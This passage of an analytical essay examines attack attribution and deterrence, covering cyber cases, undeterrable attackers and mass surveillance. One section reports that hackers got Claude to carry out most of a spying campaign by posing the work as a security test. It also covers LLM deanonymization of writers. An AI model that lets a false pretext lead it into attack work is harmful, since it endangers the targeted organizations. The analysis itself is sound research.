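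Motive can narrow the list of suspects further, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages or watch attackers from inside the attackers' own networks. Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. Even states need time to do this, and they may not have it in a crisis.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay published a formal model in 2015 that explains why anonymous attacks are common against low-value targets and rare against high-value ones. His article shares the title *Tipping the Scales* with the later work on AI. An ambitious attack gives the intruder more chances to make a mistake, and its victim has more reason to pay for an investigation and to retaliate. If Lindsay is right, the huge number of unpunished minor intrusions is weak evidence about attacks that could kill people.

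### Cases from 1998 to 2026

In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Because of the timing, and because some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had coached them.

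In November 2014, hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published its employees' emails. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to earlier North Korean code and servers, but some security researchers thought the published evidence was weak. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were confident but didn't want to say how they knew. Rid and Buchanan favor publishing more evidence because it makes accusations more believable and lets outside experts improve the attribution, but they accept that it can expose sources and methods.

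During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down the Games' website and Wi-Fi. The code contained traces typical of North Korean hackers. A month later, Kaspersky's analysts showed that one of the most convincing traces did not match the rest of the program, which meant the attackers had forged it. North Korea's record made it a believable suspect, as the model by Baliga and colleagues would predict. But North Korea was taking part in the Games, while Russia had a grievance because the International Olympic Committee had banned its team over doping. American prosecutors eventually charged officers of Russian military intelligence.

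Attribution has since become faster and more routine. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI named North Korea five days later and published the addresses holding the money so that other companies could block it. That August, agencies from 13 countries jointly linked Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign against telephone companies, to three Chinese firms that serve the country's military and intelligence services.

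Experts can still disagree about who carried out an attack. On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. The security company ESET linked the attack to a group in Russian military intelligence. In January 2026 Poland's national cyber response team linked it to a different group, one that Western governments associate with Russia's security service, the FSB. Because both groups have been tied to the Russian state, a government deciding whether to respond to Russia might not need to know which attribution was right, though a prosecutor would.

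| Case | Time until someone publicly named a culprit | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Under two months | Convictions in the United States and Israel |
| Sony, 2014 | 25 days | Sanctions, and charges against a North Korean programmer in 2018 |
| Pyeongchang, 2018 | 15 days unofficially, 32 months officially | Charges against six Russian officers |
| Salt Typhoon, from 2021 | About three years, mostly before anyone noticed | Sanctions on one company |
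| Bybit, 2025 | 5 days | A request to block the stolen money |

The teenagers, who lived in the United States and an allied country, are the only people in the table known to have been punished by a court.

### What the culprits did next

Exposure often interrupts an operation. According to Rid and Buchanan, Careto's operators shut the operation down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Two other groups retreated although Kaspersky had not named a suspected country, so they were probably not reacting to a threat of punishment. Once a security company publishes details of an attacker's tools and servers, other potential victims can block them, which is denial rather than punishment. Another group, however, moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

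In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report exposing a hacking unit of the Chinese army. The activity Mandiant had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until almost 160 days after the report.

The United States then added penalties. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five officers from the unit, and in 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury impose sanctions on hackers, as War on the Rocks' *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (2015) recounts. That August, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies.

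In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. This is probably the best evidence that identifying hackers and threatening their government can reduce attacks. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi. Xi was also reorganizing the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. And FireEye could count only the breaches it knew about, so part of the fall may have come from hackers getting better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

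Charges did less to restrain Russia. Sixteen months after prosecutors charged the officers over the Pyeongchang attack, hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's army used, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion. Western governments blamed Russia, which had little reason to worry about another indictment when it was about to start a war.

American officials also blamed North Korea for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and for WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, so its government had little more to lose from new ones.

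In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 drew a retaliatory cyberattack within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. They concluded that cyberattacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. But the 89 do not include responses such as sanctions or criminal charges, and no list of known attacks can include those that governments considered and abandoned. Blagden thinks the second omission matters more, because nobody can observe the cases in which deterrence succeeds.

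Criminals can also escape punishment if a government shelters them. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) observes that these criminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and that some gangs include government hackers earning extra money. When ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, in May 2021, the FBI named the gang within three days. But suspects in Russia, like those in the Salisbury case, seldom face trial even after they are named.

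Identification can still hurt such gangs in other ways. In 2019 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian gang Evil Corp, which made it illegal for American victims to pay it. The gang kept changing the names of its ransomware so that victims would not know whom they were paying. In February 2024 a British-led operation seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang, and three months later officials named its alleged leader. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 35 percent that year. But the drop is weak evidence that naming people deters them, because police had also taken LockBit's equipment and undermined its partners' trust.

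Charges have some effect even without extradition, because they make foreign travel risky. In July 2025, Italian police at a Milan airport arrested a Chinese man whom American prosecutors had accused of hacking for Chinese intelligence.

In most of these cases, investigators identified the right country or gang within weeks, but governments lacked a penalty they were both able and willing to impose. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had shelved plans to sanction China's main intelligence agency over the Salt Typhoon hacks, to protect a trade truce. Rid and Buchanan had warned that without meaningful consequences, attackers might stop fearing exposure. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that the lengthy analysis needed for attribution also discourages governments from relying on punishment.

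Deterrence may be stronger against worse attacks. Uribe and colleagues quote a report in which the first Trump administration expressed confidence about deterring cyberattacks severe enough to count as a use of force, but much less confidence about deterring milder ones. This is plausible, since a government would be more willing to retaliate for deaths than for stolen emails, but few attacks have tested it.

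### Retaliating without knowing who attacked

Blagden argues that the victim of an anonymous attack may not need to identify the attacker. Punishment works by damaging something the attacker values. An attacker trying to change a victim's behavior has to reveal what change it wants, which shows the victim something the attacker values. If an unknown NATO member attacked Russia's computers, for example, Russia could hurt the guilty country by retaliating against an interest that all NATO members share.

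Attackers can try to disguise their aims, but Blagden thinks they cannot hide them completely without giving up the benefit. He suggests the victim rank the interests the attack serves and begin with the most likely. If a suspect publicly gives up whatever it gained from the attack, the victim can treat that as a sign of innocence and move on to the next suspect.

He accepts that this will not work against people who hack for fun or money, since they make no political demands. He also warns that retaliation could hurt innocent people, and that one country could frame another by launching an attack that seems to serve the other's interests.

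The Sony and Pyeongchang cases partly support Blagden's approach. The threats over the film pointed to North Korea, and at Pyeongchang the likely motive was a better guide than the forged code. But in Solar Sunrise, Iraq had the most obvious interest in disrupting the American deployment, so under Blagden's approach the United States might have punished Iraq for something three teenagers did. His theory does not cover recreational hackers, but a victim that doesn't know who attacked it cannot tell whether the attacker was one. Iraq also could not easily have shown its innocence by renouncing the benefit, because that would have meant welcoming the deployment.

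Blagden's main example is Stuxnet. Iran could not be sure whether Israel, the United States or one of their allies was responsible. It later struck at the interests of several suspects. It supported attacks on Israel by Hezbollah and Hamas, and it attacked American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco, where malware disabled 30,000 computers. Blagden thinks Iran failed to deter its enemies because it was too weak, not because Stuxnet was anonymous. That may be so, but no public evidence links Saudi Arabia to Stuxnet.

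Punishing a shared interest also gives each suspect less reason to hold back. Suppose ten governments share an interest, and the victim will damage it once in any year when at least one of them attacks. A government that does not attack still has an 87 percent chance of being punished that year if each of the other nine has an independent 20 percent chance of attacking. Attacking raises its risk by only 13 percentage points, compared with 80 points if there were just two suspects. Blagden's threat therefore works best against a small group, or one whose members can restrain each other, as close allies sometimes can.

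It would do little against an attacker who only wants to kill people. Such an attacker makes no demand that the victim could refuse, and nobody can undo the deaths.

### Attacks that AI agents carry out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that hackers ran largely through the company's AI model, Claude. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*), the campaign targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work independently. The hackers had deceived Claude by presenting the work as a security firm's test of defenses.

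Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that several analysts were cautious because Anthropic had not released the technical evidence they needed to check the attribution. Outsiders had faced a similar problem after the Sony attack, but this time a private company held the evidence.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes another group that used AI to speed up its operations, this time against military, diplomatic and defense targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The evidence included an operator who spoke Russian and used a distinctive online nickname, and a choice of targets that fitted Russian interests.

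Technical skill is becoming a less useful clue to who carried out an attack. CyberScoop, summarizing the September report, wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users were now distinguished by how well they organized the AI's work. This weakens the argument that severe attacks are easier to attribute because few people could carry them out. Some requirements would still narrow the list of suspects, such as the centrifuges needed to test something like Stuxnet.

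Lohn expects AI to both help and hinder attribution. Investigators could use it to search much more evidence and reach a conclusion in time for it to matter, before public anger fades. But if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same model to write their code, investigators could learn less from the code about which of them was responsible. An AI could also imitate another group's methods. A government could place AI agents around the world that would be hard to trace back to it, much as governments now use private hackers.

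Lohn points out that if attackers have to run AI on a company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and keep records for investigators. Nobody else has those records if attackers can run an equally capable model on their own machines. Anthropic discovered both campaigns because the hackers had used its model, so publicly known cases may make AI-run attacks look easier to trace than they are.

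For deterrence to work, somebody who controls an AI agent has to fear punishment, even if the agent doesn't. Lohn suggests that a victim who captured an attacking agent might study how it would respond to threats or defenses. That would be less useful if the agent's owner could change its instructions.

### Recognizing writers and models

Language models can also help identify people from their writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested AI agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. They summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web access to identify the person. The agents identified 226 people correctly and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to investigate.

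All the users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The agents' answers, like the predictions about engineered DNA, are better for finding leads than for proving guilt.

Newer models can often identify a writer from a single text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 without web access or a list of candidates. The model identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also identified the usernames behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. When its stated confidence was at least 25 percent, it was right 87 percent of the time.

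But the models can identify only people whose writing is familiar to them. A related model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly attributed 92 percent of stories by writers it rated as very familiar and none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Sending an anonymous threat would therefore carry some risk of exposure for a well-published scientist but very little for someone who had never published anything. Having an AI rewrite the threat would only partly reduce the scientist's risk.

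Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model they tested did better than 35 percent on texts from eight other developers. Computer code can also be traced to the model that wrote it. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment that matched code to one of five language models with 95.4 percent accuracy.

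Knowing which model wrote the malicious code is a little like knowing which reactor made a bomb's plutonium. Investigators can identify the supplier, whose records may show who the user was. This helps much less if anyone can download the model, because the developer then has no record of who ran it.

### Making owners answer for their agents

Some researchers want AI agents to carry identification. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. Chan and colleagues discussed linking an agent's actions to a legally accountable person or company in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed digital credentials that would let a website check who an agent was acting for and what its owner had authorized it to do.

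Such a credential would show who was responsible without an investigation, somewhat like a validator's signature on Ethereum. But hackers would not volunteer to label their own agents, so the schemes would restrain them only if websites and cloud companies refused to deal with unidentified agents or limited what those agents could do. That would be partly deterrence by denial. Lohn notes that having to set up accounts and identities can already slow attackers down, and that infrastructure companies could slow them further by verifying their customers' identities.

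Identification would also create new ways for the wrong person to be blamed, since an attacker could steal a credential or take over an honest person's agent. A court would then have to decide whether an owner who had been careless about security should pay for the damage. If the true owner lived in a country that shelters hackers, investigators would learn the owner's name from a valid credential but have no way to make an arrest.

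## Evidence on attackers whom punishment does not deter

Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, the existence of undeterrable people "renders deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". His figure of one in a million implies about 8,000 such people worldwide.

Most would-be attackers would lack the means. If only one in a thousand could make a particular weapon, eight would remain. Attribution would not reduce that number, because all eight would attack even if they were certain to be punished.

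Attribution could still prevent many other attacks. Suppose that 800,000 people, or one in 10,000 worldwide, would destroy a city if they expected to get away with it, and that 8,000 of them would do so regardless. If one in a thousand of each group has the means, there would be 800 attackers without attribution, but only eight with perfect attribution and severe punishment. Deterrence would prevent 99 percent of the attacks, but attribution would not stop the other eight attackers.

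Whether civilization survives eight attacks depends on how much harm each one does. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 percent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people.

| Deaths per attack | Deaths if eight people attack | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 80 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 800 million | 12 |
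| 1.2 billion | At least 1.2 billion | 1 |

Access to the weapon matters just as much. If anyone could make it, all 8,000 could attack, and they would reach the threshold if each bomb killed 150,000 people. If only one in a million such people could make it, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that any of the 8,000 could.

Bostrom argues that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will choose almost any action, however self-defeating, but he does not derive his figure of one in a million from data. He also expects more people to think of such an attack once somebody has carried one out.

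### Attackers who expect to die

Mass shootings in the United States come close to testing what happens when capture is certain. The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database* covers people who shot and killed at least four others in public. Of the 25 most recent attackers it lists, from March 2021 to August 2025, 13 died and police arrested the other 12. Six fled the scene, but none escaped. Attackers who survive will spend the rest of their lives in prison or face execution, as the project's co-founder James Densley explains in WhoWhatWhy's *Inside the Mind of the American Mass Shooter*. Anyone planning such an attack could learn this from the news, and the attacks have continued. But nobody can count the people this knowledge has deterred.

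Many mass public shooters apparently wanted to die. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) covers 202 of them between 1966 and 2025. During the attack, 35.5 percent killed themselves and another 20 percent provoked the police into killing them. Suicide is rare among people who commit most other kinds of homicide. Peterson and Densley think mass shootings often resemble suicide crises in which the person also attacks others.

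Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi found a similar death rate. Their paper *Sharing information to stop mass shootings (SISMS)* (2026) examined 175 attackers from 1999 to 2024 who had shown identifiable warning signs. According to their *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (2026), 96 of these attackers (55 percent) died in the attack, while only 23 fled and 10 surrendered.

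A death does not prove that the attacker expected to die, and some survivors may have intended to die. Evidence about what attackers felt beforehand is less consistent. The Violence Project reports that 69 percent had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites an analysis in which only about 15 percent of those who attempted suicide during a shooting had previously expressed suicidal thoughts. The gap suggests that the figures depend heavily on definitions and on how thoroughly researchers search each attacker's past.

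Terrorists seem less inclined to die than mass shooters. McBride, Haney and colleagues (2024), at the research organization CNA, studied 320 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Only 19.3 percent had a history of suicidality, intended to die in the attack, or killed themselves during or just after it. The others might have cared about prison. But the terrorists who killed four or more people were more like mass shooters in this respect. One likely reason is that an attacker who does not need to escape can keep killing for longer.

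Suicide attacks abroad show that organizations can recruit people to die for a cause. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) report 41 such attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 in the four years from 2000 to 2003. Thousands more followed during wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere.

The American shootings allow a rough check on Bostrom's figure. From 1966 to 2025, the country had about 3.4 mass public shooters a year in a population that averaged about 270 million, or one per 80 million people. At that rate, a person's chance of becoming one over 60 years of adult life would be about 1 in 1.3 million. The chance of becoming one who also commits suicide or provokes the police into shooting would be about 1 in 2.4 million.

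That is fairly close to one in a million, but it counts people over a whole lifetime. If the willingness to attack usually lasts about a year, only one American in 145 million has it at any given time. At the same rate, the world would have about 55 such people at once rather than 8,000. Even 55 may be too high, because Peterson and Densley note that the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people but 16 to 26 percent of its mass public shootings.

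But this count leaves out attackers who failed, killed fewer than four people or used something other than a gun. It also includes many who would not have wanted to destroy a city. More than half the shooters had a direct connection to the place they attacked, such as a job or a school, which suggests that many had a particular grievance.

Under the lower estimate, if everyone had the means, 55 people a year would each destroy a city, and the world would lose more than 500 cities in a decade. If one in a thousand people had the means, there would be an attack about every 18 years. The world could probably survive losing a city that often, but not a pathogen that killed a billion people each time.

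How long someone remains willing to attack also affects which weapons are dangerous. A person in a crisis that lasts a few months could use a weapon that takes an afternoon to build, but might recover before finishing one that takes two years.

### Wanting to kill everyone

Few people who are willing to die also want everyone else to die. A bomber who dies to free a country presumably wants its people to survive. *Who shapes global risk?* describes a 2018 framework by the philosopher Torres for identifying people who would kill everyone if they could. The framework excludes most conventional terrorists for this reason.

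Attackers whom punishment does not deter have varied motives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists fanatics who believe the world must end to be saved, environmental extremists who want to save other species from humans, and people who think human extinction is the only way to end suffering. It also lists school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before dying.

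These attackers also have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes between killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global war and causing human extinction. Someone who wants a global war might hope to be on the winning side, and so might have something to lose.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death, but its members hoped to survive. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and that his followers could live through it. In March 1995 five members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Each had a driver waiting to help him escape. Police found Asahara two months later, hiding at the cult's compound, and Japan executed him and 12 followers in 2018.

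Fear of the authorities did not restrain Aum and may even have hastened the subway attack. The cult expected a police raid and apparently hoped the attack would disrupt it. Its members had already committed several murders, for which Japan could execute them, so another attack added little to the punishment they faced. Earlier arrests would probably have done more to prevent the attack than the threat of harsher punishment.

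Aum also shows how hard it can be to turn a wish for mass death into a working weapon. It had money, trained scientists and years to prepare. Bostrom notes that it sought nuclear and biological weapons, as al-Qaeda did, and would probably have used them. But the anthrax Aum sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill. Other destructive people may be more skilled. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, was an expert on the disease, although nothing suggests that he wanted to kill everyone.

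In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. According to Just Security, he believed in efilism, an ideology that rejects human procreation and regards humanity as a threat to all life. He was willing to die and hostile to human life in general, but his weapon was a car bomb.

American officials have begun to track such people, though their figures are easy to misread. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators in September 2025 that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, according to PolitiFact. He said "a large chunk" concerned nihilistic violent extremism, which he defined as violence motivated by a deep hatred of society. The 1,700 investigations amount to about five for every million Americans. But the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* reports that most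 of the nihilistic cases involve 764, a network that preys on children online. ISD's *Recent US perpetrators indicate shift in extremist landscape, rise in nihilistic violence* (2026) describes a smaller group of recent attackers who expressed contempt for humanity and wanted civilization to collapse.

No good estimate seems to exist of how many people combine a wish to kill everyone, a willingness to die and the necessary skill, but the number could be very small. If 8,000 people were willing to die in an attack, one in a hundred of them wanted to kill everyone, and one in a thousand of those had the skill, the expected number would be 0.08. However, an attacker could cause universal destruction without wanting it, because someone who released a contagious pathogen to punish one city could not confine it to that city.

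### Reducing the number of attackers

The most obvious reply to Bostrom is that people whom punishment does not deter are rare. This is a good reply if devastation would take hundreds of separate attacks, since there may not be hundreds of capable and determined attackers. If a single attack is enough, their rarity only makes the disaster less frequent.

Another reply is that weapons both easy to make and hugely destructive may not exist. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, treats this as an open question on which much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk depends. He recounts that the bomb designer Ted Taylor thought anyone who had the plutonium could easily build a crude nuclear weapon. If Taylor was right, access to such a weapon depends largely on plutonium, a scarce material that governments can control. But a discovery could remove this kind of obstacle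 without much warning.

Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fires hardly ever start there, so its inhabitants might know nothing about fire. Once they understood the chemistry, any of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. He adds that the danger can depend on circumstances people can change. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how many people are already immune.

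The group of willing attackers can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to who these people are and what made them destructive. He suggests that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He therefore recommends deradicalization programs and resistance to totalitarianism, and warns that more surveillance could radicalize more people.

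Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, and he gives no figures on real attackers. Most American mass shooters grew up in a democracy, so totalitarianism explains little about them. But there is better support for his broader point that researchers can study such people and perhaps reduce their number. The Violence Project found that 47 percent of mass shooters had told someone about their plans and that 81 percent had shown signs of crisis. Peterson and Densley recommend suicide prevention, teams that assess threats, and court orders that temporarily remove guns from people in crisis. They also advise officials to give attackers less publicity, because some people imitate earlier shootings. These measures could work on someone who doesn't fear punishment, because they are meant to change what the person wants or can do.

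Bostrom answers that halving the number of undeterrable people would probably reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number is somewhere between 1 and 8,000 and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the number of undeterrable people from 8,000 to 4,000 then helps only if devastation takes more than 4,000 attackers, which has about an 8 percent chance.

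On the same assumption, a larger cut, from 8,000 people to 80, would remove about half the risk. The same reasoning applies to deterrence. In the earlier example, perfect attribution reduced the number of capable attackers from 800 to eight. If the number needed lies between 1 and 800, with the same kind of uncertainty, this reduction would remove about 69 percent of the risk. Deterrence would therefore help substantially, though it would still be inadequate, as Bostrom says.

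Ćirković accepts that the number may never reach zero and thinks a reduction would at least buy time. Bostrom sees the most promise where few people can use a new weapon at first. If the skill were limited to the staff of certain laboratories, careful screening of job applicants could reduce the risk for several years. Screening would help much less once anyone could make the weapon.

### Deterring an attacker's helpers

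Trager and Zagorcheva argue that studies of suicide terrorism have focused too much on the moment just before the bomb goes off. A major attack also needs leaders, financiers, people who arrange travel and supplies, and often a place to prepare. Many of these people expect to survive the attack.

Financiers are often less committed than bombers, and they have money and freedom to lose. Governments cannot find all of them in advance, but after a large attack they can assign more investigators to trace the money. Trager and Zagorcheva think it can be worth pursuing a financier even when the diplomatic harm outweighs the value of punishing that one person, because it may discourage others. They also expect governments that support small attacks to be more cautious about large ones, which would bring heavier retaliation. In conventional terrorism, investigators traced the deadliest attacks most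 often, which partly supports this.

Losing one helper can stop a complicated plan. If a plot needs five people in different roles, and the threat of punishment gives each a 50 percent chance of refusing, the organizers have only a 3 percent chance of filling every role. If they can ask up to three candidates for each role, that chance rises to 51 percent. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when replacements are scarce.

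Threats can also work better early in a plot. The planning for September 11 took about five years and included recruitment, fundraising, visas and flight lessons. At the start, the chance of success is low, so a smaller risk of arrest may be enough to discourage someone. Even a person willing to die in an attack that was sure to succeed might not risk prison for one that would probably fail.

Trager and Zagorcheva suggest deterring people who care more about their cause than their lives by threatening the cause. In the southern Philippines, the American and Philippine governments accommodated some political demands of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed separatist group. The governments could withdraw those concessions if the Front cooperated with al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva think such groups might even supply intelligence on al-Qaeda's agents. The Front signed a peace agreement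 in 2014 and later led the region's government.

Another of Trager and Zagorcheva's examples is a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged it generally successful. Within months of their article's publication, Israel and Hezbollah were at war, and Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into Israel. The agreement may have limited violence for years, but limiting attacks is not enough when a weapon must never be used.

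Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence fails against highly motivated attackers whose goals are exactly opposed to the defender's. Deterrence requires an outcome that both sides prefer to fighting, and no such outcome exists for someone who wants everyone dead. They thought that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaeda fitted this description. Such a group may stay quiet while it prepares a larger attack, so a government could easily conclude that deterrence is working when it is not.

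Threatening to punish helpers is least effective against the attacks that worry Bostrom most. Someone who can build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery needs no financier. The shopkeeper who sells the battery does not know what it is for, so the threat would only make shopkeepers refuse everyone or demand proof of innocent use. Helpers may also share the attacker's beliefs. After the Palm Springs bombing, prosecutors accused a man with similar views of supplying explosive chemicals. He left for Poland days after the attack, apparently to avoid arrest, but if the accusation is true, the risk of arrest had not stopped him from helping.

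### Attackers whom punishment cannot reach

Some attackers fear punishment but do not expect it. In the earlier model, the expected penalty is qsP, where q is the chance of identification, s is the chance that the punisher is able and willing to act, and P is the penalty. P is close to zero for an attacker who does not care about prison or death. If nobody can punish the attacker, s is close to zero, though P may be large. Better attribution raises only q, so it deters neither kind of attacker.

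The remedies are different for a hacker whose government refuses to extradite him, because he may want to stay out of prison as much as anyone does. Other countries can make travel risky for him, seize his money or put pressure on his hosts. Their success depends partly on what they are willing to give up. After Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, Italy released the leader of the group responsible. Trager and Zagorcheva attribute this to the American government's unwillingness to accept the diplomatic damage of getting Italy to change its mind.

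A very powerful attacker may have no host to pressure. A state that can destroy its victim's forces in a first strike can ignore the victim's threats, as could a superintelligent attacker able to survive retaliation. A second-strike capability or strong allies would restore the victim's threat against the state. Even an attacker who cares about punishment and can be reached still comes out ahead if the largest available penalty is smaller than the gain, as with the capped penalties in the simple models.

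Punishment also cannot reach an attacker who dies before investigators arrive, whether or not he wanted to die. A terminally ill attacker might dread prison but know that he would die before any trial. A punisher can then threaten only what the attacker leaves behind, such as an organization, a political cause or a family. Trager and Zagorcheva warn, however, that threatening relatives may increase support for the attackers. If an attacker acts alone, has no cause and cares about nobody, the punisher has nothing to threaten.

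## Identifying attackers afterwards compared with watching everyone beforehand

Police may be able to stop an attacker who does not fear punishment, but only if they find that person before the attack. Bostrom describes an extreme way of doing this, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.

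In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments could use such a device. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

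The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI programs and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests that the system could send anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities, with identities attached, only if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating.

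He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. The $140 is an illustration, not a forecast, but he thinks that at this price the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

The AI would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each wearer once in ten years, officers would have to check 800 million false alarms a year. If they wrongly ordered an arrest in one case out of a thousand, they would arrest 800,000 innocent people. Even if all of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people plotted an attack that year, that would be a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would accept locking up innocent people at that ratio after the ruin of a few great cities. But with only 55 plotters,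 the lower estimate based on American mass shootings, the ratio would be about 14,500 to one.

### Recording everything and looking later

Bostrom's option of hiding identities until an investigation needs them suggests a milder system. The tags would record just as much, but no person or program would examine the recordings as they came in. A court would unlock the relevant ones only after an attack.

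| | Live monitoring | Sealed archive |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Everything the tags see and hear | The same, kept for months or years |
| Who examines the recordings | AI programs, then officers | Investigators with a court's permission |
| When | Immediately | After an attack |
| Cost of overlooking an attacker | The attack goes ahead | The attacker escapes, and others have less to fear |
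| Cost of suspecting an innocent person | Questioning or arrest over an attack that nobody planned | Possible punishment for someone else's attack |

With the archive, most people would never have to explain to an officer what they were carrying home, even if it was a battery and a pane of glass. Investigators would also suspect far fewer innocent people, though a mistake could be more serious.

Identifying attackers afterwards might require all the same recordings as watching everyone beforehand, because nobody knows in advance which room or which afternoon will matter. After a bombing, a record of whose phones were nearby might be enough. An attack with a pathogen is harder to trace, because patients might fall ill weeks after the release, and the attacker might have spent months before it working alone indoors. Phone locations would not show what the attacker had been doing there.

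The archive is more intrusive than live monitoring in one respect, because it has to keep everything, while a live system could delete each recording once the AI had found nothing suspicious in it. A government that seized a live system could watch people from that day on. If it seized the archive, it could also find out who had gone to a protest five years earlier, when going had seemed safe.

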